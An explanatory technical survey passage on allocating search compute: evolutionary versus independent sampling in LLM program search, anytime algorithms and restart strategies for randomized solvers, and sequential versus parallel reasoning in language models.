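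Forcing the search to stay diverse did not reliably help. The researchers tried rejecting new solutions that closely resembled earlier ones, sometimes using a second language model to judge whether the differences mattered. This usually increased diversity, but scores stayed about the same or fell. In circle packing, the average best score was 2.44 without these measures and between 2.04 and 2.34 with them, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. Successful searches also lost diversity as they concentrated on good solutions, so similar attempts are a problem only if the search has settled on a poor solution.

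The quality of the first 15 solutions, by contrast, tended to predict the final result. The researchers therefore spent part of the budget on parallel attempts until the best score levelled off, then gave 15 of the best solutions, excluding near-duplicates, to the sequential harnesses. Averaged over the twelve harnesses, this beat both purely sequential and purely parallel search on all five tasks for the same total number of tokens. For three established systems, the researchers passed on only the best parallel solution, and the final scores rose by 2% to 21%.

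In OneMax, large generations waste the most work at the start, when many changes are improvements and all of them lead to the same goal. In program search, early attempts may determine which approach the search follows, so it can help to compare many of them before refining any. Feedback is more useful once the search has found an approach worth refining.

*Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) reports a similar pattern for programs that divide a mobile network's capacity among services. Each run used 64 proposals from the same language model. The evolutionary search used 16 for independent first attempts and the rest for 12 rounds of four revisions. Its results kept improving as it used more proposals, while prompting the model without feedback gained little after the first few attempts.

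### Comparisons with independent sampling

Other experiments have found little benefit from elaborate evolutionary systems. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) compared them with two simple methods on equal budgets. One takes the best of many independent programs. The other generates a batch, shows the model some of the programs that ran successfully, and generates another batch. In every setting, at least one of the simple methods matched or beat the evolutionary system. These results suggest that much of the added complexity helps little, but they do not show that feedback is useless, since the batch method also uses it.

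Many comparisons count proposals, though some proposals can take far more compute than others. A model that revises a program must first read it, along with any other examples in the prompt. *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?* (2026) measured this for a version of the evolutionary system ShinkaEvolve, where example programs filled almost half of some prompts. With 600,000 tokens, this version tested only 26 programs per problem, while a method that wrote each program in a single call, without revising any, tested 95. Each revision therefore had to be worth nearly four fresh attempts to justify the tokens it used. The paper's own method, FlashEvolve, uses fewer tokens by showing the model at most two programs at a time.

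*LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) repeated the comparison with independent sampling, giving each method the same number of tokens, and reran candidate programs to check their scores. On one task, the reruns eliminated an apparent fivefold improvement and the ranking of methods based on it. Selecting the highest-scoring programs also favors programs whose scores are too high because of scoring errors.

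A comparison at one budget may not hold at another. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) tested three evolutionary methods on five tasks, varying the number of separate runs and the length of each. The best balance between the two depended on the method, the task and the total budget. On one task, the method that ranked worst with a single run ranked best with forty. On another, the usual number of iterations was well above the best number, so more, shorter runs would have used the budget better.

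*Discovering Practical Algorithms for Least Squares Using Language Models* (Pirazzini and Lange, 2026) compared several ways of splitting 200 proposals between longer runs and more runs. The goal was a faster program for *least squares*, the standard method of fitting a formula to data by minimising the squared errors. All the methods started from the same program, and only correct solutions to the test problems earned full credit for speed.

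On one task, evolution with ShinkaEvolve produced a program 1.71 times as fast as the starting one. The best of 200 independent proposals was 1.48 times as fast as the starting program, so the evolved program was about 16% faster than the sampled one. Dividing the 200 proposals among 2, 5 or 10 separate evolutionary runs gave similar results. On another task, a single evolutionary run produced a program 1.15 times as fast as the one from independent sampling and 1.23 times as fast as the one from two runs of 100 proposals each.

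Two runs of 100 therefore did worse than 200 independent attempts, even though they used more feedback. Luck may explain this, since separate runs of the same method can find different programs. The comparison matched proposals but not tokens, which favours evolution because its prompts include earlier programs. The evolutionary search was also not fully sequential, since it could have up to twelve proposals in progress at once.

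The starting point mattered more than how the budget was divided. When Pirazzini and Lange gave the model a basic least-squares program and less information about the task, none of 200 independent attempts improved on that program. With a better starting program and fuller instructions, both evolution and independent sampling beat the standard methods.

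## Anytime algorithms, restarts and the case for independent runs

Some search programs can stop at any moment and return the best answer they have found so far. *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning* (Dean and Boddy, 1988) named these *anytime algorithms*. For example, a program might start with a workable set of delivery routes and gradually improve them. If it stops early, the routes are longer than necessary but still reach every address. *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems* (Zilberstein, 1996) explains that these algorithms suit problems where finding the best possible answer would take too long or cost more than it is worth.

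A program's *performance profile* gives the quality of its answer as a function of its running time. We can use the profile to help decide when to stop the program, and whether to spend a budget on one long run or several short ones.

### Programs that need to know their budget

An *interruptible* algorithm can be stopped without warning and still return an answer. A *contract* algorithm needs to know its running time in advance. For example, a route planner might use the time available to decide how finely to divide the map. If it is stopped early, it may have no answer.

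In *Composing Real-Time Systems*, Russell and Zilberstein (1991) proposed making a contract algorithm interruptible by running it with a budget of one minute, then two, four, eight and so on, and keeping the answer from the longest completed run. The worst time to interrupt this schedule is just before a run ends. The eight-minute run ends at minute 15, and until then the best available answer comes from the four-minute run. If the deadline had been known in advance, a single run could have used all 15 minutes, which is 3.75 times as long. In general, when the last completed run took 2ⁿ minutes, the ratio is at most (2ⁿ⁺² − 1)/2ⁿ, which is always less than four.

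Zilberstein, Charpillet and Chassaing (1999), in *Real-Time Problem-Solving with Contract Algorithms*, proved that no sequence of budgets on a single processor guarantees a ratio below four. This ratio applies to time, so the loss in quality may be small if the performance profile is nearly flat by then.

Adding processors reduces the ratio of elapsed time to the longest completed run, but increases the total processor time. *Scheduling Contract Algorithms on Multiple Processors* (Bernstein, Perkins and colleagues, 2002) showed that the best possible ratio with m processors is (m + 1)^((m+1)/m)/m, which is 2.6 for two processors and 1.3 for sixteen. Multiplying this ratio by m gives the total processor time relative to the longest completed run, which rises from 4 with one processor to 5.2 with two and 20 with sixteen.

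### One long run or several short ones

Suppose the delivery program has 100 minutes. It can make one run of 100 minutes, or ten independent runs of 10 minutes and keep the best result. The better choice depends on its profile:

- **Steady gains:** Each minute of searching shortens the routes by 1 km on average, with a standard deviation of 1 km, regardless of what happened before. The long run saves 100 km on average. The short runs save 10 km on average, with a standard deviation of 3.2 km, so the best of ten saves about 15 km.
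- **Sharply diminishing gains:** Each run approaches a limit that depends on its random starting routes, and halves the remaining gap every two minutes. The limits have a mean of 50 km and a standard deviation of 10 km. The long run saves 50 km on average. The short runs get 97% of the way to their limits, and the best of them saves about 63 km.
- **Getting stuck:** A run has a 30% chance of finding a good way to group the deliveries, in which case it saves 90 km within 10 minutes. Otherwise it saves 20 km and never improves further. The long run saves 41 km on average. At least one of the ten short runs finds the good grouping 97% of the time, so the best of them saves 88 km on average.

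If the short runs' results follow a normal distribution, the best of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations better than the mean. Ten short runs therefore beat one long run, on average, when 1.54 standard deviations is more than a run gains between minute 10 and minute 100. The short runs can win only if their results differ. If every run in the second example approached the same 50 km limit, the short runs would save only 48 km.

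In the last example, the program could also make its short runs one after another and stop as soon as one saves 90 km. It would have the same 97% chance of success, but use 32 minutes on average instead of 100. Xing and colleagues' bandit rules for program search make fuller use of the results, which determine after each call which run to continue.

### When extra runs cost nothing

In other problems, any correct answer will do, and only the time needed to find one varies. In *satisfiability*, for example, the task is to set each variable to true or false so that every logical condition in a given list is met. Many programs for this make some choices at random, so their running time can vary greatly between runs on the same problem.

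Suppose a program is equally likely to succeed in any second, however long it has already been running. Its running time then follows an *exponential distribution*. If the average is T, the chance that the program is still running after time t is e^(−t/T). The chance that k independent copies are all still running is this number raised to the power k, or e^(−kt/T). The time until the first copy succeeds therefore also follows an exponential distribution, with an average of T/k. Each of the k copies runs for T/k on average, so their total work is T, the same as for a single run. Ten processors, for example, finish ten times sooner on average. Restarting doesn't change the expected time to success either, because an old run is no closer to success than a new one.

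This is a good approximation for some real programs. Gomes, Selman and colleagues (2000) cite evidence in *Heavy-Tailed Phenomena in Satisfiability and Constraint Satisfaction Problems* that it usually fits *local search*, which starts with a complete trial answer and changes it a little at a time. But if each copy needs s seconds of preparation before it can succeed, the total work rises to T + ks.

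Running copies in parallel wastes work if running times vary too little. Suppose a run is equally likely to take any time between 50 and 150 seconds, so the average is 100. The faster of two runs takes 83 seconds on average, so running both until one finishes uses an average of 167 seconds of processor time. Ashur and Har-Peled (2025) point out in *Quickly Avoiding a Random Catastrophe* that restarts don't help either, because a run that has already lasted a while is closer to finishing than a new one.

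### When a new run is better than an old one

Suppose a run finishes in 10 steps with probability one half, and otherwise takes 10,000. A single run takes 5,005 steps on average. If it has not finished after 10 steps, it has another 9,990 to go, so it is better to start again. Each new run has an even chance of finishing within 10 steps, so a searcher that restarts needs two runs on average, or 20 steps.

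Running k copies at once also helps, because they are all slow with a probability of only 1/2ᵏ. The first copy finishes after 10 + 9,990/2ᵏ steps on average, and the total work is k times that:

| Method | Average time in steps | Average work in steps |
|---|---|---|
| One run, never restarted | 5,005 | 5,005 |
| Two copies at once | 2,508 | 5,015 |
| Thirteen copies at once | 11 | 146 |
| One run, restarted every 10 steps | 20 | 20 |
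| Two copies at once, restarted every 10 steps | 13 | 27 |

Without restarts, running thirteen copies takes the least total work, but still seven times as much as a single processor that restarts. A searcher has to start many copies to be reasonably sure that one is fast, and without a restart rule, all thirteen keep working until one finishes.

Thirteen processors finish about 450 times as fast as one uninterrupted run, but only because that run is a poor sequential program. By the simulation argument, a single processor could switch between the thirteen runs and do about the same 146 steps of work. Gomes and colleagues attribute similar speedups in hard search problems to the chance that one of several runs finishes early.

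The saving therefore comes from making the runs independent, so that unlucky choices in one run do not affect the next. It does not depend on whether the runs happen at the same time or one after another. A sequential searcher can keep its runs independent by ignoring everything about a failed run except that it failed.

### Why some running times have heavy tails

Many satisfiability programs use *backtracking*. The program assigns values to variables one at a time, and when it finds a contradiction, it goes back and changes an earlier choice. Gomes and colleagues suggest that a few critical variables largely determine the rest. If the program sets them correctly at the start, it soon finds values for the others. If it makes a bad choice early on, it may try an exponential number of combinations of the other variables before it goes back far enough to correct the mistake.

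A simple model shows how this produces a heavy tail. Suppose the program enters a dead end at least d levels deep with probability 0.6ᵈ, and exploring a dead end d levels deep takes 2ᵈ steps. The chance of spending more than x steps in a dead end is then about 0.6^(log₂ x), or x^(−0.74). This is a power law, like the Pareto distribution of scores that can make best-of-N effective, but here the extreme values are harmful because they are long searches.

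In *Boosting Combinatorial Search Through Randomization* (Gomes, Selman and Kautz, 1998), the chance that a run took more than x steps to schedule matches among 12 teams fell roughly as x^(−0.7). If that pattern continued for all x, the average running time would be infinite. Real problems have a finite number of combinations, but often far too many for any program to try them all. With two independent runs, the chance that both take more than x steps is the square of the chance for one, or roughly x^(−1.4), so the average time until the first run finishes would be finite.

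Restarts remove the heavy tail. If a run has probability p of finishing before the cutoff, the chance that n runs all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls exponentially with n. Wörz and Lorenz (2021), in *Evidence for Long-Tails in SLS Algorithms*, proved more broadly that, under mild mathematical conditions, some restart rule lowers the average running time if running times are *long-tailed*. Running times are long-tailed when a run that has lasted long enough is almost certain to last at least another minute.

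### A measured example

The 1998 study tested restarts on a planning problem about moving packages between cities by truck and aeroplane, written as a satisfiability problem with 2,160 variables. A leading program, Satz, took 108 minutes. The researchers made Satz choose at random among options that it rated about equally good, and restarted it after a fixed number of backtracks:

| Cutoff in backtracks | Runs that succeed | Average total backtracks |
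|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.003% | 147,816 |
| 8 | 0.16% | 5,509 |
| 16 | 0.9% | 1,861 |
| 250 | 1.8% | 13,456 |
| 128,000 | 32% | 307,550 |

With a cutoff of 16, more than 99% of runs failed, but the program solved the problem in 95 seconds on average, 68 times as fast as the original. Most uninterrupted runs took over an hour, so the original's time was not unusually long. The 95 seconds do not include the experiments the researchers ran to find the best cutoff.

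The table follows from a general formula. If a run finishes before the cutoff c with probability p, an average of (1 − p)/p runs fail before the first success, and each failed run has length c. The average total is therefore c(1 − p)/p plus the average length of a successful run. Raising the cutoff from 16 to 250 makes each failed run nearly 16 times as long but only doubles the chance of success.

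Restarts helped much less on a block-stacking problem, where the researchers found no heavy tail. The average time fell only from 30 minutes to 23. The 2000 study also found no heavy tails in problems without a solution, where a backtracking program has to rule out every possibility and cannot finish early through luck.

### Restarting without knowing the best cutoff

If the searcher knows the distribution of running times, the best rule is to use the same cutoff for every run, because a failed run gives no new information about the next one.

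A searcher who doesn't know the right cutoff might double it after each failure. With contract algorithms, where longer runs always give answers at least as good, doubling multiplies the time needed by at most four. When success depends on luck, the slowdown can be arbitrarily large. In an example from Ashur and Har-Peled, a run has a 1% chance of finishing in one second and otherwise never ends. A fixed cutoff of one second succeeds after 100 seconds on average. With doubling, the searcher still needs about 70 runs for an even chance of success, and the seventieth would last 2⁶⁹ seconds, much longer than the age of the universe.

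Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman solved this problem in 1993 with the following sequence of cutoffs:

1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8, …

Each extension of the sequence repeats everything so far and then appends the next power of two. The fifteen runs listed include eight of length 1, four of length 2, two of length 4 and one of length 8, so each length gets eight steps in total. The best length therefore gets a fair share of the time, whichever it is, because the number of lengths to cover grows only logarithmically with the total number of steps.

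If the best strategy for someone who knows the distribution takes T steps on average, this sequence takes at most a constant times T log T. No strategy can guarantee a better growth rate without knowing the distribution. In the two-outcome example, the sequence takes about 137 steps on average, compared with 20 for the ideal cutoff and 5,005 without restarts.

Ashur and Har-Peled found an even simpler rule with a similar guarantee, which is to choose each cutoff at random, with the probability of t steps proportional to 1/t². Many processors can follow this rule without coordinating.

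These guarantees leave out constant factors. In the 2000 study, Gomes and colleagues found that Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman's sequence was often too slow in practice. Good cutoffs tended to be similar for problems of the same kind, so a cutoff chosen from experience with earlier problems could work better.

### Robots and portfolios

*Faster Sampling-Based Motion Planning via Restarts* (Amato, Ashur and Har-Peled, 2025) applies these methods to a robot that must find a path around obstacles. A standard program grows a tree of random movements until one branch reaches the goal, but an unlucky early branch can make a narrow gap harder to find. Restarts made the program at least three times as fast in many cases, but gave no advantage on a task where running times varied little.

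The usual remedy for unlucky runs is to start a copy on every available processor and wait for the first to finish. Parallel restart strategies were four to eight times as fast on tasks where the plain copies always succeeded. On one harder task, the plain copies never succeeded, while the restart strategies usually did. Amato and colleagues point out that if a run has a 1% chance of finishing in a reasonable time, 64 copies will all fail about 52% of the time.

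Restarting throws away partial work. Pausing unfinished runs and resuming them later avoids this, but in theory it can reduce the work by at most a constant factor. In the experiments, the overhead of keeping paused runs outweighed the benefit.

A searcher can also combine different programs in a *portfolio*. Suppose program A solves half of all problems in 1 minute and the other half in 100, and program B does the reverse. Either program alone averages 50.5 minutes. A single processor that alternates between them needs about 2 minutes, even if nobody knows in advance which program suits which problem. Gomes and Selman (1997), in *Algorithm Portfolio Design*, note that the programs in a portfolio can run in parallel or take turns on one processor. They also found that many short runs of the same randomised program often make a good portfolio.

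Restarting is a mistake if the unfinished run contains useful progress. In all nine comparisons with fully matched token budgets in *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026), language models did better when they continued their own partial reasoning than when they started again. But *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026) found that always continuing was better than always restarting for only two of four models.

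## Language models: one long chain or many short ones

A language model can use extra computation in several ways. It can write a longer chain of thought before it answers. It can answer, reread its answer and revise it, repeating this until the budget runs out. Or it can answer the question many times independently, and then a program takes the most common answer (a *majority vote*) or an evaluator picks the best one. Some methods mix these, for example by starting sixteen separate chains and revising each answer once.

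Snell and colleagues compared several of these options in 2024, and most later work on the question cites their paper. Researchers have since reported conflicting results on whether one long chain or many short ones makes better use of a fixed compute budget.

### A problem that needs a long chain

*Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) constructs a problem on which one long chain has an enormous advantage over many short ones. The problem uses two identical, unconnected networks of points joined by lines. The starting point is at one end of one network, and each network has a possible destination at its far end. The model must say which destination is connected to the start. It receives only a list of the lines in random order, with the points numbered at random, so it has to follow the lines to find out.

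Each network is a row of junctions. Two paths lead from each junction to the next, one twice as long as the other, and they look the same at first. Suppose there are 100 such pairs, with 10 steps in each short path and 20 in each long one. The shortest route then has 1,000 steps.

The theorem describes a searcher who begins at the start and can ask for the neighbours of any point found so far. At each junction, the searcher can follow one unexplored path for 10 steps, then try another if the next junction isn't there. There are three unexplored paths: the short one, the long one, and the other path back to the previous junction. The short path is equally likely to be the first, second or third choice, so each junction takes 20 queries on average and the whole row takes about 2,000. With 2,600 queries, the theorem gives a success rate of at least 98%.

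A searcher with only 1,200 queries has 200 more than the shortest route needs. Each wrong choice uses at least 10 extra queries, so the searcher can make at most 20 mistakes and still arrive. The chance of choosing correctly is at best even at each of the 100 junctions, so the probability of making so few mistakes is less than one in a billion. It would therefore take more than a billion short searches, on average, before one reached the destination. A majority vote would need far more. A searcher who runs out of queries can only guess between the two destinations, and the few searches that arrive have to outweigh the random errors among all those guesses.

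In general, with d pairs of paths and short paths of length l, one search of slightly more than 2ld queries almost always succeeds when d is large. If each search is instead limited to a fixed percentage below 1.5ld queries, the number of searches needed for a reliable majority vote grows exponentially with d. Shortening the chain by less than half can therefore require more chains than it is practical to run.

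This result applies to a language model only if the model also searches by moving from points it has found to their neighbours. Mirtaheri and colleagues give reasons to expect this, based on known limits on how many links a transformer (the usual type of language model) can follow without writing out intermediate steps. They acknowledge that the assumption has no direct proof.

For transformers themselves, they prove a weaker result, which compares chains of a fixed length, such as 100 tokens, with a chain that can grow with the network:

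1. A circuit with a fixed number of layers can closely approximate one forward pass of a transformer.
2. A chain of fixed length repeats the forward pass a fixed number of times. Stacking the circuits therefore still gives a fixed number of layers, however large the network is.
3. A majority vote over many such chains adds only one more layer.
4. The chains involve random choices, but some fixed list of choices works for every network of a given size, so the designer can build that list into the circuit.
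5. If the vote were reliably better than chance, this circuit could be used to decide whether two points in any network are connected. Complexity theorists generally believe that no circuit of this kind with a practical number of gates can do so.

A chain whose length grows as a fixed power of the number of points can find the answer by ordinary step-by-step search. If the belief in step 5 is correct, the number of fixed-length chains needed to match the long chain grows faster than any fixed power of the number of points. The proof concerns the hardest networks of each size and does not cover, for example, chains half as long as the problem requires.

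Mirtaheri and colleagues also trained small transformers on networks with up to five junctions, each with a dead end. Some models learned from examples of shortest routes, and others from records of a *depth-first search*, which follows one path as far as it goes and then returns to an untried branch. All the models trained on the same number of tokens.

On the largest networks, the models trained on search records found a valid route every time, while those trained on shortest routes succeeded 0.0% of the time. The models trained on shortest routes could not identify the short branch and had not learned how to continue after a wrong turn. Their results across networks were close to those of a random walk, which would find the shortest route in the largest network once in 768 tries. At that rate, a 95% chance of at least one success requires about 2,300 samples.

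Three existing models with 32 billion parameters followed a similar pattern on a smaller network. They needed about a thousand tokens of reasoning, some of which described their approach, before they did noticeably better than chance. When the chains were shorter than that, a vote among as many as 64 of them helped little.

The paper is inconsistent about whether longer chains still beat more chains once chains are long enough to succeed fairly often. In its results section, a small model does better with longer chains than with more chains at every total token budget. But according to its discussion section, lengthening chains has diminishing returns, so adding chains eventually takes less compute for the same improvement.

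### Two studies with opposite results

*The Sequential Edge* (Sharma and Chopra, 2025) tested five open models on two years of AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 problems a year, and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. In the parallel method, a model wrote 3, 6 or 9 independent chains, and a program combined their answers by voting. In the sequential method, the model wrote the same number of steps one after another, each time rereading its earlier reasoning with an instruction to look for gaps and errors. Each chain or step could be up to 4,096 tokens long, so both methods had the same total token limit. The model received no outside feedback.

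Revision scored higher in 43 of the 45 combinations of model, test and number of steps, or 95.6%, with one tie and one loss. With six steps or chains, the percentages of correct answers included:

| Model | AIME 2025, revision | AIME 2025, parallel | GPQA-Diamond, revision | GPQA-Diamond, parallel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 60.0 | 46.7 | 60.6 | 57.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 60.0 | 53.3 | 72.7 | 71.2 |
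| Qwen3-30B | 66.7 | 30.0 | 65.7 | 63.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 76.7 | 30.0 | 80.3 | 68.2 |
| Kimi-K2 | 63.3 | 43.3 | 74.8 | 73.7 |

Across all 45 combinations, the lead averages 32 percentage points for the two Qwen models on AIME, 9 points for the other three models on AIME, and 4.5 points on GPQA-Diamond. One AIME problem counts for 3.3 points, and five of the wins are by a single problem.

The token limit may explain much of the lead on AIME, where a solution can easily take more than 4,096 tokens. A parallel chain has to stop at the limit, and if it hasn't produced a valid answer, it is left out of the vote. A sequential chain can continue its unfinished reasoning in the next step, which makes it a longer chain of thought rather than a revision of a finished answer. But the limit is probably not the whole explanation. In a separate test on GPQA-Diamond, Sharma and Chopra made Qwen3-30B use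 its entire budget under both methods, and revision still led by 6.6 to 8.9 points at budgets from 2,000 to 16,000 tokens.

The score also depends on how the steps are combined. With six steps, Qwen3-235B scored 83.3% on AIME 2024 when the vote gave some steps more weight than others and 76.7% with a simple majority, both far above the 40% for parallel chains. The paper's figures for GPT-OSS-20B are inconsistent. Its main results list 60% on AIME 2025 with six steps, but no rule scores above 50% in its comparison of seven voting rules. Parallel chains scored 46.7%, so the size of the sequential lead is uncertain.

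Gu, De and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*. They tested models that write long reasoning before each answer, including Qwen3, smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, and Google's Gemini 2.5. The models answered mathematics problems from AIME 2025 and 167 programming problems from LiveCodeBench. In the sequential method, a model answered up to eight times in a row, with either its latest answer or all its earlier ones in view, and the last answer counted. In the parallel method, the researchers chose mathematics answers by majority vote and chose the program that passed the most tests. They used the example tests supplied with each problem and similar ones written by Gemini.

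Parallel sampling did better on both sets of questions. In mathematics, asking a model to answer again worked better than asking it to find and fix problems in its previous answer. When asked to find and fix problems, the Qwen3 models sometimes became less accurate from one round to the next.

But Gu and colleagues compared the two methods at equal numbers of solutions, not equal numbers of tokens, and models wrote much less reasoning in later rounds. When Gemini 2.5 Flash could see all its earlier answers to a programming problem, its average reasoning eventually fell below 2,000 tokens, even though the researchers had set no limit. Eight parallel solutions therefore used more computation than eight sequential ones, so the comparison does not show which method is better when both use the same number of tokens.

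The two designs differ in several ways that could affect the result:

| | Sharma and Chopra | Gu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Matched quantity | Maximum number of tokens | Number of solutions |
| Room for each attempt | 4,096 tokens | Up to about 32,000 tokens, or no set limit for Gemini |
| What later attempts can use | All the earlier reasoning | Earlier answers, with the reasoning removed or summarised |
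| Sequential result | A vote among the steps | The last answer |
| Better method | Revision, in 43 of 45 cases | Parallel sampling |

Both results may therefore be correct under their own conditions. If the limit interrupts the first attempt, a second step gives the model computation it still needs, but if the first attempt finished, the model often just writes a similar answer again.

### Why later answers add little

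Gu and colleagues tested three possible reasons why the parallel method did better: that only the parallel method chose among several answers, that long prompts made the models less accurate, and that seeing earlier answers made new ones less varied.

To test the first, they applied the same voting and selection to the sequential answers. In programming, this recovered some correct programs that later rounds had broken, which narrowed the gap but did not close it. In mathematics, voting did not help. Even with a perfect evaluator, which picks a correct answer whenever there is one, the gap stayed as large or grew. Sequential attempts were thus less likely than parallel ones to include a correct answer.

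For the second, they placed up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant computer code before each programming problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 62.2% of the problems on a single try without the extra code and 63.2% with the most extra code. Choosing the best of eight solutions gave 77.8% in both cases. The sequential method also did worse when the model saw only its latest answer, even though the prompt was then hardly longer than in the parallel method.

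The evidence for the third reason was stronger. The researchers converted solutions into lists of numbers, as Sakarvadia and colleagues did for program search, and measured how similar they were, with identical solutions scoring 1. For programs by Gemini 2.5 Flash, the average similarity was 0.88 in parallel sampling and 0.96 in sequential sampling. On one AIME question with the answer 735, Qwen3-14B answered 147 in its seventh and eighth attempts, with nearly the same explanation. On another problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro submitted an identical program in its fifth, seventh and eighth attempts, after failing the same test each time.

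The researchers then combined the methods by drawing many independent solutions from a prompt that already contained a sequence of earlier ones. The first draw was better than a fresh attempt, but further draws added less than they did without the earlier solutions. Sharma and Chopra found a similar tradeoff when they asked a model for jokes. Its independent attempts covered a wider range of subjects than its revisions did.

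One possible mechanism involves *induction heads*, components in Qwen3-14B that find earlier passages resembling the current one and help the model continue in the same way. Gu and colleagues found that these heads drew on earlier answers as the model wrote a new one, whether those answers were right or wrong.

These tests make lost exploration a better explanation than long prompts or the lack of a vote. They do not fully separate lost exploration from the shorter reasoning in later rounds, because no test made a model reason as long in its eighth attempt as in its first. A model that reasons less has fewer chances to find a different approach, so the two may have the same cause.

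### Feedback from outside the model

In most of these experiments, the model had to judge its own work, but Gu and colleagues could give it better feedback on the programming problems. LiveCodeBench has a few public tests for each problem and many private ones. When the model received errors from only the public tests, a wrong program that passed them got no further correction. When it also received errors from the private tests, sequential sampling caught up with parallel sampling for Gemini 2.5 Flash and a 14-billion-parameter model, but not for a 7-billion-parameter one. A programmer would not normally have such complete tests.

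A model can benefit from learning only that its first answer was wrong. *ReAPO* (Dao, Morton-Ferguson and colleagues, 2026) compared independent answers with retries on AIME 2025, using the small model Qwen3-1.7B-Base. In the sequential method, an evaluator checked each first answer. If it was wrong, the model received that answer again with an instruction to reflect and try something else. With a budget of k responses, the parallel method drew k independent answers, and the sequential method started k/2 chains of up to two answers each. A problem counted as solved under either method if any answer was correct.

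Independent answers did slightly better than retries when there were very few responses. With many responses, retries were more efficient, needing only about 1,200 to match the success rate of 2,048 independent answers, a reduction by a factor of about 1.7. This may be because the first few independent answers already differ from one another, while later ones increasingly repeat earlier mistakes. A retry can avoid at least one of those mistakes.

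Dao and colleagues also used retries during reinforcement learning. Their method rewards each attempt separately, so a failed answer gets no credit for a later success. With it, a 0.6-billion-parameter model reached the best accuracy of a standard method that used twice as many independent answers per question, and generated 39% fewer tokens. When the researchers asked for a second attempt even when the first was correct, the model used more tokens and became less accurate.

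During training, a model with four billion parameters almost stopped repeating its failed answer on the second attempt. Smaller models improved less. Training with a clear signal of failure can therefore reduce repetition, so having earlier answers in the prompt does not make it inevitable.

Another remedy is to control which answers the model sees. Yu, Di and colleagues (2025) proposed *reward filtering* in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute*. An evaluator scores each new answer, and only answers above a threshold enter the prompt for later attempts. Otherwise, the method works like best-of-N.

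Their theory treats a language model as a mixture of styles learned from different kinds of text. Suppose a model answers a hard question in a careful style 1% of the time and in a hasty style otherwise. Careful answers are right one time in ten, and hasty answers one time in a thousand. An independent answer is then right about 0.2% of the time, so best-of-N needs about 500 tries on average. If the prompt contains enough answers typical of the careful style, the model will almost always continue in that style and need about ten tries. Under this theory, no selection of earlier answers in the prompt can do better, because the model can only change how it mixes the styles it already has.

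Suppose the filter needs about b samples to find suitable examples, and best-of-N needs M samples to solve the problem. If M is no larger than b, filtering saves nothing. If M is larger and one style is far better than the average answer, filtering reduces the number of samples to roughly √(bM), apart from logarithmic factors. With b = 100 and M = 10,000, the number falls from 10,000 to roughly 1,000. The proof assumes that high-scoring answers are clearly more typical of the best style than of any other. If the evaluator often gives high scores to bad answers, the filter will fill the prompt with them and make the problem worse.

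Yu and colleagues tested the method on five sets of questions with two small Qwen3 models, giving every method the same number of answers. Filtering beat both best-of-N and reusing recent answers without filtering, although the other methods caught up on three of the sets at large budgets. On MATH500, a set of math problems with five difficulty levels, filtering was best at every level with 128 answers per question. Unfiltered reuse was slightly worse than best-of-N on the three easier levels and substantially better on the two harder ones.

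On a scale from 0 to 1, score thresholds from 0.93 to 0.97 worked about equally well, while 0.90 let in too many poor answers and 0.99 rejected too many good ones. Showing the model its three highest-scoring answers instead, however low their scores, worked less well. On a hard question, all three may be wrong, and the model may then repeat their errors.

### Training a model to backtrack

Another way to improve sequential search is to train a model on examples of it. Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025), in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, did this with two puzzles, CountDown and Sudoku. In CountDown, the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to reach a target, such as 3 × 5 + 7 + 2 = 24. The Sudoku puzzles started with only about 20 of the 81 squares filled in.

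For each type of puzzle, the researchers trained two kinds of small transformer from scratch. *Backtracking models* learned from complete records of depth-first searches, including the mistakes, and wrote out their own search as one long text. *Direct models* learned only from correct solutions and made many independent attempts. A puzzle counted as solved if any attempt was correct, since a program can easily check a solution. The researchers compared the two kinds on 200 new puzzles, using the same number of arithmetic operations for each kind.

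The direct models beat the backtracking models on CountDown but lost to them on Sudoku. The puzzles differ greatly in depth. A CountDown solution has only three steps, and there are just 1,152 possible sequences of moves, so a model that guesses well can often succeed within a few tries. A hard Sudoku has about 60 empty squares, and one wrong digit can spoil everything after it. Each independent attempt has to get the whole sequence right, while a backtracking model can undo a mistake and keep the rest of its work.

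The training examples were also worse for CountDown. The depth-first searches solved only 57% of the CountDown puzzles but about 98% of the Sudokus. On CountDown, the backtracking models copied the search's inefficiencies and came close to its limits, so making them larger didn't help. The direct models had no search to copy and found more efficient strategies. They improved with size, and of the puzzles they could solve at all, they solved most within ten attempts.

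Writing out every step was also wasteful. When the researchers left one intermediate step out of each CountDown record, the backtracking model learned to do that step internally and became about as accurate as the direct model. Training on a mixture of 32 search strategies also helped, but not enough to beat the direct model.

Reinforcement learning changed how the two CountDown models compared. The researchers trained both models further on puzzles they had already seen, rewarding correct solutions. The backtracking model then solved nearly 70% of new puzzles with its longest chains. This was well above the 57% solved by the search it had originally imitated, and about as many as the direct model had solved before this training. The backtracking model also began to search differently from the examples it had learned from.

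After training, the direct model solved a little over 40% of puzzles on the first try, a large improvement. But its attempts became so similar that extra ones added little. Most of the puzzles it now solved on the first try were ones it could previously solve in some of 64 attempts. Training made these occasional successes reliable but reduced the variety that parallel sampling depends on.

These models had at most 144 million parameters and were trained only on puzzles, so the exact findings may not apply to large language models. They still help explain why comparisons of sequential and parallel methods can give different results for different models. A model's training affects both how well it revises and how varied its independent answers are.

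### What decides the outcome

The way compute is measured can change which method appears better. When a transformer writes a token, it compares that token with all the earlier ones. One chain of 4,000 tokens takes about 8 million comparisons, while four chains of 1,000 tokens take about 2 million in total. The rest of the arithmetic is the same for both. A long chain therefore takes more compute than several short ones with the same total number of tokens, and the difference grows with length. Qin and colleagues include this extra compute in their comparison, but a count of tokens or answers leaves it out.

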